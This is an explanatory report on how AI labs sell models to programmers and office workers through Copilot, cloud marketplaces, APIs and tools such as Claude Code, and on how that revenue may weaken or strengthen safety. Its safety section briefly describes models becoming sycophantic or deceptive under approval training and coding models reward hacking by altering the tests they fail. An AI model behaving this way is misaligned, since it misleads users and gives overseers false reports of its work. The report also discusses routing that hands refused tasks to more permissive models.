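# Selling AI models to programmers and office workers, and how the revenue affects labs' safety decisions

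## How AI models are sold for work and how revenue can affect safety

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the leading AI models. They earn a large and fast-growing share of their income by selling those models for work, mainly for writing software and for office tasks such as drafting documents and searching email. The market still has a lot of room to grow. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures.

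AI labs depend on revenue from the models they sell, and they also decide how long to test a model before release, which uses to forbid, and whether a model is too dangerous to sell. Critics expect that dependence to weaken safety over time. Labs have answered that revenue pays for safety work, and that businesses won't keep buying a tool they can't trust. Either side could be right in a given case, depending largely on what the customer is buying and from whom.

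### One request, from the editor to the bill

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks GitHub Copilot to fix some code that fails its tests. Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside code editors. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells it, but most of the models behind it come from labs. The programmer picks a model from a menu, say Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and types a one-sentence request.

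Copilot adds the relevant code to that sentence and sends both through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one company send requests from its software to another company's model and pay for each one. According to GitHub's hosting documentation, requests for Claude models go to servers at Amazon, Anthropic or Google, and requests for OpenAI's models go to OpenAI or Microsoft's cloud. GitHub runs its own filters for harmful content on both the requests and the responses.

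Before the model processes text, software splits it into small pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The customer pays one rate for input tokens and a higher rate for output tokens. Output includes the "reasoning" that some models generate before they answer, so a two-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

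A quick question would end there, but repairing the code takes an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. It opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and each round uses more tokens. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Copilot AI Credits*, a guide for state agencies, gives 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens as a typical session. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of November 2026. A repair of that size therefore costs 80 cents, half for input and half for output, excluding the separate rates for text that the model stores and reuses. On GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, the same session costs one cent.

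The insurer pays a fixed monthly price for each seat, which is a subscription for one named user. Each seat includes an allowance of credits that the company's users share. When the allowance runs out, the insurer can pay for more or let the tool stop. Charging for the amount of model work is called usage-based billing, and Copilot moved to it in June 2026. Before then, a short question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same, which GitHub (2026) called unsustainable. After the change, revenue tracks token use much more closely than the number of users, so a seller gains when customers hand longer tasks to agents.

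### Four routes to the buyer

The insurer bought its model *inside another company's software*. This route gives a lab access to customers who already have a contract with the software company, but the lab has less direct contact with them. GitHub bills the customers and also offers them competing labs' models. In November 2026 it listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These models can differ in safety. In its hosting documentation, GitHub warned that one Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7 Code, might be "less aligned than other Copilot models", and advised customers to run their own evaluations before turning it on.

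A second route is the *cloud marketplace*, a store run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft where businesses buy other companies' models through their existing cloud account. Large companies often promise their cloud provider a minimum amount of spending, and much of the marketplace's appeal is that purchases can count toward that minimum. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* states that Claude purchases count in full toward such a promise to Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS customers can get Claude in two versions. In one, Anthropic operates the service and processes the data, while AWS handles the billing. In the other, Amazon Bedrock, AWS processes the data within its own systems. The difference matters for safety because whoever processes the prompts is best placed to notice that someone is misusing the model.

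Companies can also buy *directly through the API* and have their own programmers build the model into a product or an internal system. OpenAI names Duolingo, Spotify and Morgan Stanley among those that do. This route overlaps a little with the first, since a company that sells software with a model inside may itself be an API customer of the lab, but the two differ in whom the final user pays.

Finally, labs sell *their own tools* directly to the people who do the work, which puts them in competition with companies they also supply. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are coding agents that customers can get with a subscription. Anthropic's *Claude 4*, a 2025 product announcement, covers all four routes. Anthropic offered the new models through its API, on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and in Claude Code. GitHub planned to use one of them in Copilot, and the announcement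 included praise from Cursor and Replit, which sell their own coding tools.

### From the first API to coding agents

OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers in June 2020, offering models from its GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models: sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work; few companies could run such large models themselves; and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused them. Three months later, OpenAI (2020) announced that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 for use in its own products. GitHub (2021) then previewed Copilot, which used an OpenAI model trained on public source code to suggest lines of code as the programmer typed. GitHub (2022) began charging individuals for it in June 2022. For office workers, Microsoft (2023) announced that large organisations could buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant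 built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, from 1 November 2023.

Coding agents became mass products in 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February, and OpenAI launched its agent, Codex, on 16 May (*Introducing Codex*, 2025), reusing the name of the model behind the first Copilot. An agent uses far more tokens than a tool that completes a line of code, so labs can sell more usage. It also edits files and runs commands, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has reviewed it.

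### Harm to the customer and harm to everyone else

If the agent deletes or leaks the insurer's files, the buyer is harmed. A lab has some commercial reason to prevent this customer harm, because the insurer can complain, refuse to pay or change supplier. Third-party harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so they can't put pressure on the lab by cancelling a subscription. For example, a criminal might use a model to break into a hospital's computers or, at the extreme, someone might use one to help build a biological weapon.

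The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes this as a market failure. A company's development costs don't include all the harm its product does to society, so it may invest too little in prevention, especially where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Courts could in principle make labs pay for the harm, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this, because responsibility is spread across the model's maker, the companies that build on it and the users. In the insurer's case, up to four companies are involved in a single request.

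Some harms to third parties also hurt the customer. When an AI agent leaks an insurer's client records, the clients can sue the insurer or leave it, so the insurer will press its suppliers to prevent leaks. The market protects third parties to the extent that their losses also become losses for the buyer. It gives almost no protection to a cyberattack victim who has no link to any customer.

Labs address the most serious of these dangers in a frontier safety policy, a set of published rules on which dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what safeguards each requires. These rules usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the lab must tighten security and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues summarise a version of OpenAI's policy in which a "High" level of capability requires safeguards, and a "Critical" level requires halting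 further development until the safeguards meet a set standard. A lab can therefore lose sales when its model crosses a threshold, but it sets the thresholds itself and can usually change them. Some jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have added transparency duties, but no standardised outside audit exists yet.

Labs also publish a system card with a model, which reports on its abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI (2025) issued one for Codex on launch day. It covered the model's training and the closed environment, without internet access, in which each agent ran.

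### Ways revenue could weaken safety

Testing takes time, and a model earns nothing until it is released. Bengio and colleagues note that a lab that delays a release for extra tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. This pressure is probably strongest where customers can easily switch models, as they can from Copilot's menu. Evidence that it affected a particular release would include the dates when testers received the model and when the lab released it, ideally compared with the lab's earlier practice, or a system card that was published late or not at all.

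Serving paying customers also competes with safety work for people and computing power. Chips are scarce, and those used to serve customers could be running safety experiments. In spring 2026 GitHub paused some new Copilot purchases and tightened usage limits to keep the service reliable. GitHub is not a lab, but a lab with the same shortage has to decide whose computing power to limit, and research that brings in no money is an easy candidate. Good evidence of whether safety research loses out would be a lab's internal allocations, or a comparison of the resources it publicly promised with what its safety team received.

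Labs can also loosen their rules. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed every application built on its API before the application could go live, so sales could grow only as fast as the reviewers worked. Any seller has a motive to relax a rule like that, but it may also have a good reason, such as finding that the rule mostly blocked harmless uses. Comparing dated versions of a policy shows what changed, but linking the change to revenue requires more evidence, such as a lost contract or a competitor's release shortly before the change, or a record of the argument inside the company.

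The last route doesn't require anyone to choose money over safety. Labs train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic (prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy). They cite a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief, while scoring about the same on standard tests. A similar problem in coding is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by altering the test that its code was failing. A customer in a hurry may be just as happy with this as with a real fix. Experiments can settle more about this route than about the other pressures, because researchers can change the training signal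 and measure what happens.

### Ways revenue could strengthen safety

The simplest argument that revenue helps safety, which OpenAI made in 2020, is that sales pay for safety research. Safety research on the most capable models requires access to them and a lot of computing power, and both are expensive. But the same revenue also pays for making models more capable, so total revenue is little evidence of how much goes to safety. Safety spending that kept pace with revenue would support the argument.

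Buyers may also demand safer products. Anthropic told prospective customers that the Claude 4 models took shortcuts and exploited loopholes less often than an earlier model, so it used less cheating as a selling point in that case. Contract terms and customers leaving after a failure would be stronger evidence of this demand than advertising. The demand should do most to reduce harm to the customers themselves.

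Reputation is the more promising mechanism for protecting third parties. A lab that sells to banks and hospitals has a lot to lose from a scandal, even if the victims never bought anything from it. But this mechanism works only if people hear of the harm and can trace it to the model. It would be a good sign if a lab accepted a visible loss to prevent such a harm before anyone had complained.

Labs also learn how their models fail by selling them. Bengio and colleagues stress that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure, and that test scores predict real behaviour poorly. OpenAI made the same argument for its API. But labs learn about these failures only after people have been exposed to them, and learning requires looking at what customers do, when business customers often insist on privacy. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs to detect harmful use, an exception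 to the no-retention terms that cover its generally available features in Copilot. GitHub's business customers must enable that model themselves. If an incident leads to a documented fix in the next model, the case for learning from sales is fairly strong.

### Weighing staff, companies and dates

Motive is hard to establish. A lab might test a new model only briefly because it is in a commercial hurry or because it honestly judges that the model adds little risk, and outsiders can't tell which. Labs know which safety problems came up in development and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays undisclosed. A lack of public complaints therefore proves very little.

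Staff can know what a meeting decided and why, but they see only their own part of the company, and someone who lost an argument may remember the decision as negligent. Testimony deserves more weight when witnesses give their names, describe specific events, and could lose money or a job by speaking. It deserves still more when several people independently give the same account.

Company statements are good evidence of what a company did and much weaker evidence of why. GitHub said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of agent sessions when it announced terms under which heavy users would pay more. Customers could check the new terms on their bills, but they had to take the explanation, though plausible, on trust. An admission that hurts the company is stronger evidence than a reassurance, and so is a statement to investors in a securities filing, because false statements there carry legal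 penalties.

Dated decisions are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they need interpreting. OpenAI launched Codex on 16 May 2025 with agents cut off from the internet, and on 3 June it began letting users give them access. The dates establish the order of events, but not whether customers had asked for the change or how much testing came first. A dated decision is better evidence of motive when it cost the lab money, as when a lab turns away a paying customer or holds back a finished model, and one can at least ask how much the lab gave up.

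## Microsoft's Copilots: sale through existing software

Microsoft sells AI models mostly as an addition to software that businesses already use. Its two main products are GitHub Copilot, for programmers, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, for office workers. The insurer in the earlier example used GitHub Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts documents, builds spreadsheets and answers questions using a company's mail and files. A data-leak flaw in it was so serious because it has access to that mail and those files.

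Microsoft resells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and has invested in both companies, but it also trains a competing family of models called MAI. It profits when the two labs do well, and Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for April to June 2026. It can also profit by moving work from the labs' models to a cheaper model of its own.

### An addition to an existing contract

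A company that buys from a new supplier usually has to negotiate a contract and check how the supplier handles data. Microsoft's existing customers did most of this years ago. For them, Copilot is another licence on the same bill, and it works within permissions that their IT staff already manage. In one large deal, NHS England is rolling out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff. Microsoft says Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day in a trial before the rollout.

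Administrators get a fair amount of control. On GitHub they choose which models their programmers may use and how much each person may spend. In Microsoft 365 they can set budgets for groups and decide whether someone who hits a limit can ask for more. A separate product, Agent 365, lists a company's agents and their costs. But busy administrators tend to leave settings unchanged, so the seller's defaults matter a lot. In August GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge several Copilot features on its website and mobile app and turn on the merged version by default. GitHub would then keep chat data for the life of the account, instead of for 28 days as before. A business that opted out would lose Copilot on the website and the app.

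Smaller companies often buy through a reseller or IT contractor. Microsoft has about 500,000 such partners worldwide, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN. These partners give a lab whose model is used in Copilot a sales force it didn't have to build. Microsoft wants them to sell usage as well as licences. In *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (2026), Millward quotes Microsoft's head of partner sales, Nicole Dezen, on partners "expanding customer consumption over time".

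Bundles make the assistant harder to turn down. In December 2025 Microsoft launched a version for small businesses, Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, at $21 per user per month on top of an Office subscription, according to Microsoft's *ANNOUNCEMENT*. Cloud Factory's *Microsoft 365 Business with Copilot Becomes Permanent*, a reseller's price notice, lists the standard Office plan and Copilot together at $23.50 from July 2026. At those prices, a company that wants Copilot gets the rest of Office for another $2.50 per user per month. For large companies, Microsoft sells E7, a licence that combines Copilot and Agent 365 with E5 (its premium Office and security package) and Entra, which controls who can log in to what. The accounting firm EY has deployed E7 to 400,000 employees.

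Google went further with Workspace, its competitor to Microsoft 365. In January 2025 it stopped selling its Gemini assistant to businesses as a separate add-on, included it in the ordinary business plans and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month, whereas the add-on alone had cost $20. Every subscriber now pays a little for Gemini, whether or not they use it, while Microsoft still sells its assistant to most customers as an optional purchase at a considerably higher price.

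Either kind of bundle probably weakens one way customers can reward safety. A company that gets its assistant with its word processor may never compare the underlying models. A lab with a safer model would have to persuade that company to pay for a second assistant, and a company unhappy with Copilot would have to renegotiate a contract that also covers its email.

### Thirty million seats, and the missing numbers

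Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, noted in October 2025 that Microsoft had still not released sales figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot. In July 2026 Microsoft reported over 30 million paid seats, and said it had added more than twice as many seats that quarter as in the previous one.

That is a small part of the potential market. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had more than 450 million paid Microsoft 365 business seats, so roughly one in fifteen had Copilot by July. The share is probably higher among desk workers, because the total includes cheaper licences for frontline workers such as shop staff.

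Microsoft's next set of figures, given on 28 October, were mostly growth rates. In *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported that daily users of Copilot had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but he didn't give the number of daily users. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold, and Volkswagen had announced plans to deploy Copilot to over 330,000 employees. E7 had reached "millions" of paid seats. When an analyst asked about the Copilot seat total, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, confirmed that Microsoft had not updated it.

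Microsoft also didn't say how many paid seats go unused, or how much revenue either Copilot brings in. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue up 17%, but that line combines GitHub Copilot with ordinary Office subscriptions. Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users in July, but didn't separate paying users from those on the free plan.

The figures are good evidence that large companies are buying Copilots. But they don't measure how much of the money reaches OpenAI or Anthropic, so we can't tell from them how much either lab would lose if Microsoft sent work elsewhere.

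### From seats to credits

Until June 2026 a GitHub Copilot seat came with a monthly allowance of "premium requests" of any length, which agents made very expensive for GitHub. In April GitHub admitted that a handful of requests now commonly cost it more than the plan's price. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid individual plans, tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's costly Opus models from the $10 plan. On 22 April it also stopped smaller organisations from signing up for Copilot Business on its website, though existing customers could still add seats (GitHub, 2026).

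On 1 June, GitHub replaced premium requests with credits (GitHub, 2026). Each credit buys one cent of model use at the listed rates. Copilot Business stayed at $19 per seat a month and Copilot Enterprise at $39, and each seat came with credits worth the same amount as its price. Simple code completion remained unlimited on paid plans.

Once usage-based billing was in place, GitHub began to reopen sign-ups. Individual plans reopened gradually from 17 June, according to *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). New business customers who pay by card or PayPal had to wait until 1 September, when GitHub also introduced stricter vetting and payment in advance for each seat. GitHub gave reliability as the reason. Payment in advance also protects it from customers who run up a large bill and leave without paying, which is a much bigger risk when the charges for a seat have no built-in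 limit.

From June to August, existing business customers got $30 of credits with each $19 seat and $70 with each $39 seat. On 1 September these allowances fell to $19 and $39, cuts of 37% and 44%, while the monthly price stayed the same. GitHub had announced the end date in advance, but customers had three months to get used to running agents before they were billed on the permanent terms.

Microsoft is introducing usage-based billing more slowly for office work. In July it added this billing to Copilot Cowork, a feature that carries out tasks in several steps. In September Millward reported that usage-based billing would be on by default from 2 November for new licences of Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the version for companies with up to 300 seats. A month later Millward gave the date as 1 December, with an adjustable default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Resellers can turn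 the billing off by setting the limit to zero. Microsoft charges one cent per credit, so the default limit allows up to $40 of extra spending on a seat with a list price of $21.

The seat still covers everyday requests such as summarising a document, but longer agent tasks use credits. A weekly status update compiled from a few sources can cost up to 300 credits, or $3, and a briefing document with a matching spreadsheet and presentation up to $7. Analysing months of product data costs more than $7, and six such analyses would exceed the default limit.

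### A worked bill

A small software company might have ten programmers, each on a $19 Copilot Business seat, whose agents use $500 of credits in one month at GitHub's listed prices.

Each seat adds 1,900 credits to the company's shared pool, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. Ten seats cost $190 and include $190 of usage. The remaining $310 of usage is charged on top, so the bill is $500 before tax. The table compares that bill with three variations.

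| Terms | Seats | Included credits | Extra usage | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer, June to August 2026 | $190 | $300 | $200 | $390 |
| From September 2026 | $190 | $190 | $310 | $500 |
| From September, with GitHub's software choosing every model (10% discount) | $190 | $190 | $260 | $450 |
| From September, with extra usage switched off | $190 | $190 | none | $190, but agents stop early |

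In the last row, programmers working at a steady pace use up the pool around the twelfth day of the month. Copilot then stops working until the next billing cycle, except for code completion, rather than switching to a cheaper model. If a company allows extra usage but wants to cap it, GitHub warns administrators to turn on a setting that stops usage at the limit. Otherwise, they get a notification but the charges continue.

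Pooling lowers the bill when a few people use most of the credits. Suppose two of the ten programmers use $220 of credits each and the other eight use $7.50 each. With separate allowances, the two would exceed theirs by a total of $402, the other eight would leave $92 unused, and the bill would be $592.

The choice of model matters more than any of this. At 80 cents for a typical session on Claude Fable 5.2, $500 buys 625 sessions, or about three per programmer per working day. The same sessions would cost $125 on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, if they used the same number of tokens. The pool would easily cover that, so the company would pay only for its seats.

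### What the seller gains from a long run

When a seller charges a fixed price per seat, it does best if customers pay and then hardly use the product. Heavy users cost it money, which gives it a reason to ration their use, as GitHub did in April. With metering, the seller earns more from heavier use once a customer has used up the allowance. Microsoft told investors that profit margins on GitHub Copilot improved in the quarter when metering took effect. By October, credit consumption from GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since the switch.

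Microsoft still has the older incentive, because it sells per-seat subscriptions with a monthly credit allowance and charges for usage beyond it. The allowance resets every month, so a company that uses $60 of its $190 still pays $190. Microsoft earns from the credits that light users leave unused and from the extra credits that heavy users buy.

In the October call Nadella said he didn't want customers to "feel like they're token maxing", or using tokens for their own sake. But on 28 September GitHub changed its default for automatic code review from Lite to Balanced. GitHub estimates that a Lite review costs 25 cents on average and a Balanced one $1.50. Customers could still select Lite, but those who did nothing could expect to pay about six times as much per review. The new default clearly raises GitHub's metered revenue, but it is weak evidence of a motive, because a more thorough review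 may well be worth the extra $1.25, particularly when agents write so much of the code.

No source here documents how metering affects safety, so what follows is inference. A seller paid by the token has a reason to let agents work longer without asking permission, which gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes. But customers now see the cost when an agent repeats steps without making progress, which gives them a new reason to complain.

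Checking an agent's work also costs money when usage is metered. GitHub's most thorough review averages $10, and a team close to its budget may decide to skip it. Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft vice president, told Millward that companies may ration access to AI when every task is metered. She was criticising competitors who meter everyday office tasks and arguing that the per-user fee should cover them, but companies could just as easily ration the reviews that catch an agent's mistakes.

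### Software that chooses the model

Most people who use Copilot for office work no longer pick a model from a menu, as the programmer in the insurer's example did. Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries use auto mode, in which Microsoft's software chooses a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost.

GitHub has published more detail about its own version, which first checks which models are available and working reliably for each request. It then estimates how hard the task is from the reasoning required, the complexity of the code, the difficulty of diagnosing the bug and the need for tools, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). Simple tasks go to cheap, fast models and hard ones to expensive models. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) lists two models from Anthropic and two from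 OpenAI among the candidates in June. Users can see afterwards which model answered, and the software doesn't choose models that an administrator has blocked. Paying customers get a 10% discount on model costs for using it, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*.

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a newer system that can use several models on a single task. The system can work in three ways. One model can do the whole task. A cheap model can write a first attempt, which an automatic check either accepts or rejects, passing the task to a stronger model. Or one model can write a draft, which it revises once after a model from a different family criticises it.

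GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5 working alone. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of multi-step command-line tasks, HydraFusion solved 4.9 percentage points more of the tasks at an estimated 67% lower cost. On DeepSWE, which has harder problems across whole codebases, it scored 1.5 points lower and cost 36% less. These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because GitHub tuned it on the same benchmarks and reported the best configuration. But even a much smaller saving would matter to customers. In October Microsoft announced broad availability of Copilot Fusion, which also combines models.

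Microsoft is paid by the token, but it has reasons to help its customers spend less. Demand exceeds its computing capacity, so a task that uses less computing frees chips for another customer. Some of the savings also come from replacing outside models with Microsoft's own. Its MAI-Code-Flash had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot in one month, and Microsoft says that in Excel an MAI model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at much lower cost. Hood told investors in July that using a wider range of models was a chance to improve margins. Microsoft is therefore choosing between its own models and those of other companies, and neither its exact criteria nor the results are public.

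Automatic routing makes the labs compete much more often. A company might once have chosen a supplier for a year, but Nadella said in the October call that customers should want Anthropic and OpenAI to compete "not once a quarter, but for every task". The two labs' prices already look like those of close competitors. In November GitHub listed GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same four rates, for input, output, storing text and reusing it. The labs' cheapest current models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also had identical standard rates. Labs can match each other's prices for many reasons, and there is no evidence that automatic routing caused this.

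### What routing could cost a cautious lab

Safeguards can slow a model, raise its cost, or make it refuse some requests. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub has published evidence that a lab has lost routed tasks for these reasons. The following is inferred from how the two companies describe the software.

Suppose two labs' models are equally good at repairing code, and a repair costs 20 cents on either. One lab adds a second model that screens every request for signs of a cyberattack, which raises the cost to 21 cents. A programmer picking a model from a menu wouldn't care about the extra cent, but software that looks for the cheapest adequate model could send every such repair to the other lab. To avoid this, the first lab might keep its price at 20 cents and accept a lower profit, and its staff would then have to debate whether the safeguard is worth the money. If the software also considers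 speed, a safeguard that adds half a second could have a similar effect.

Refusals are more troubling, because routing can lose the lab a sale and also let another model do the refused task. If a cheap model refuses a task and the automatic check treats the refusal as a failed attempt, the task moves on to another model, perhaps from a lab with looser rules. GitHub doesn't explain how HydraFusion handles refusals. If it passes refused tasks on in this way, the system is only about as strict as its most permissive model, apart from whatever GitHub's own filters catch.

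Nadella has presented the ability to get around a model's refusals as a benefit. In July, discussing an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he told investors that "you can't be subject to the refusals of one model". He was talking about businesses that need to repair damage, and a model that refuses to discuss an attack can indeed leave defenders stuck. But customers can also switch models when the first lab had good reason to refuse their request.

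One safeguard, Anthropic's data retention, already limits sales of Claude Fable 5. Because of it, business customers must switch the model on themselves, and work from companies that leave it off can't be routed to it. GitHub hasn't said how many companies leave it off.

Several things limit the pressure. Safeguards against biological weapons should almost never block an insurer's code repair, so most of their expense is the screening itself. Safeguards against hacking are a harder case, since finding a weakness to fix it looks a lot like finding one to exploit it. Routing can also reward some kinds of safety. In its tests, GitHub counts only tasks it has confirmed were done correctly, which should penalize a model that fakes a fix if the check catches it. GitHub also lists safety among its planned improvements to HydraFusion, though the published comparison covers only quality and cost.

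A lab is best protected when no other model can replace its own, because Microsoft must then accept the model's price and refusals or do without it. That protection may not last long, since Nadella's stated goal for the MAI models is to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

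## Claude Code and the cloud marketplaces: sale by usage

Anthropic supplies models to Copilot and competes with it through its own coding agent, Claude Code. Unlike Microsoft, which would still have Office and its cloud if Copilot failed, Anthropic has only its models to sell. It earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026 and the rest from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market-research firm Sacra.

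Most of what outsiders know about these finances comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from amendments it filed in November. These figures deserve more trust than those in a press release because they are statements to investors, though the 2026 results are unaudited.

### How Anthropic came to depend on businesses

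Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It began selling models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. OpenAI had the largest consumer audience in AI through ChatGPT, while Anthropic concentrated on businesses and reached many of them through cloud providers. Anthropic's revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In the second quarter of 2026, it was $11.555 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

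About 11,900 customers who each spent $100,000 or more in the year to September 2026 provided 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic also reported a "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were now paying roughly nine times as much.

Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The payments came to less than 0.1% of those companies' expenses in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore has a lot of room to grow, but such small bills also make it easy for a large company to keep a second supplier.

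### Claude Code, and the move into office work

Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and "fully launched" it that May (Anthropic, 2025). It repairs code much as the agent in the Copilot example does. It works in a code editor, in the cloud or in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its launch and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's total run rate that February was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. Coding as a whole must have made up a larger share, because Copilot, Cursor and other coding tools also pay for Claude models.

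Claude Code's current share of Anthropic's revenue is unclear. SiliconANGLE (2026) was still citing the $2.5 billion figure in June, by which time the company's total had passed $47 billion. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the prospectus came out, an analyst named Rolfes called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of the company's growth. That is plausible, but the published figures can't confirm it.

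Individuals can get Claude Code with a subscription at $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on how much they use it. A business on the self-service Enterprise plan pays $20 per seat a month, plus API rates for all usage. On Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a session of the size used in the earlier Copilot example costs 40 cents. A company with 20 programmers who each run ten such sessions a day would pay $400 for seats and $1,680 for usage in a month with 21 working days.

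Office workers use Claude less than programmers do. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic wants to raise that figure by giving them agents too. It built Cowork, which takes on longer office tasks, and in September 2026 it began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude chat so that users wouldn't have to choose between them. Claude can now produce documents and slides and connect to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a future in which millions of autonomous agents work on assignments lasting weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

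Anthropic can lose customers when it launches products that compete with theirs. Spellbook sells contract-review software that ran on Claude models. When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which does similar work, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

### Why $81 billion and $33 billion are both right

Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Its recognised revenue, the amount accounting rules let a company record for work already done, was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year.

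Anthropic calculates its run rate by scaling 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges each up to a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Suppose a bank starts using Claude in October and spends $1 million in 28 days. Anthropic records $1 million of revenue, but its run rate rises by $13 million. If the bank stops in November, Anthropic never receives the other $12 million.

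The two measures differ widely when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's run rate was roughly $71 billion in late September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, while its revenue for the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. The run rate is the better guide to what Anthropic stands to lose next month if customers leave, but recognised revenue better reflects what it has had available to spend on safety or anything else.

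### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $8 billion, came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Google, for example, owns Anthropic shares and sells Claude on the same cloud as its own Gemini models. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on that cloud. In October, Rijo put Anthropic's total commitments to the three companies at $269 billion or more.

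Anthropic records marketplace sales "gross", according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If an insurer spends $100 on Claude through AWS, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's fee as a cost. Its revenue therefore includes the fees it pays to marketplaces, and those fees will shrink if sales fall.

The arrangement gives the cloud companies leverage, since any of them could promote its own model over Claude or push for terms that suit its customers better than they suit Anthropic's safety staff. But each also owns shares in Anthropic that would lose value in a scandal, so it has some reason to want Anthropic to be careful. The prospectus figures show how dependent Anthropic is, but they are not evidence that a cloud company has ever used that dependence to loosen a safety rule.

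### Customers can leave, but the computing bill stays

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no single customer provided more than 10%. The top five's share seems to be falling. Sacra reports that they provided 21% of third-quarter revenue, which implies that they provided nearly 30% in the first half.

Many customers, large and small, pay for what they use and don't commit to spending in future years. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, less than one quarter's revenue.

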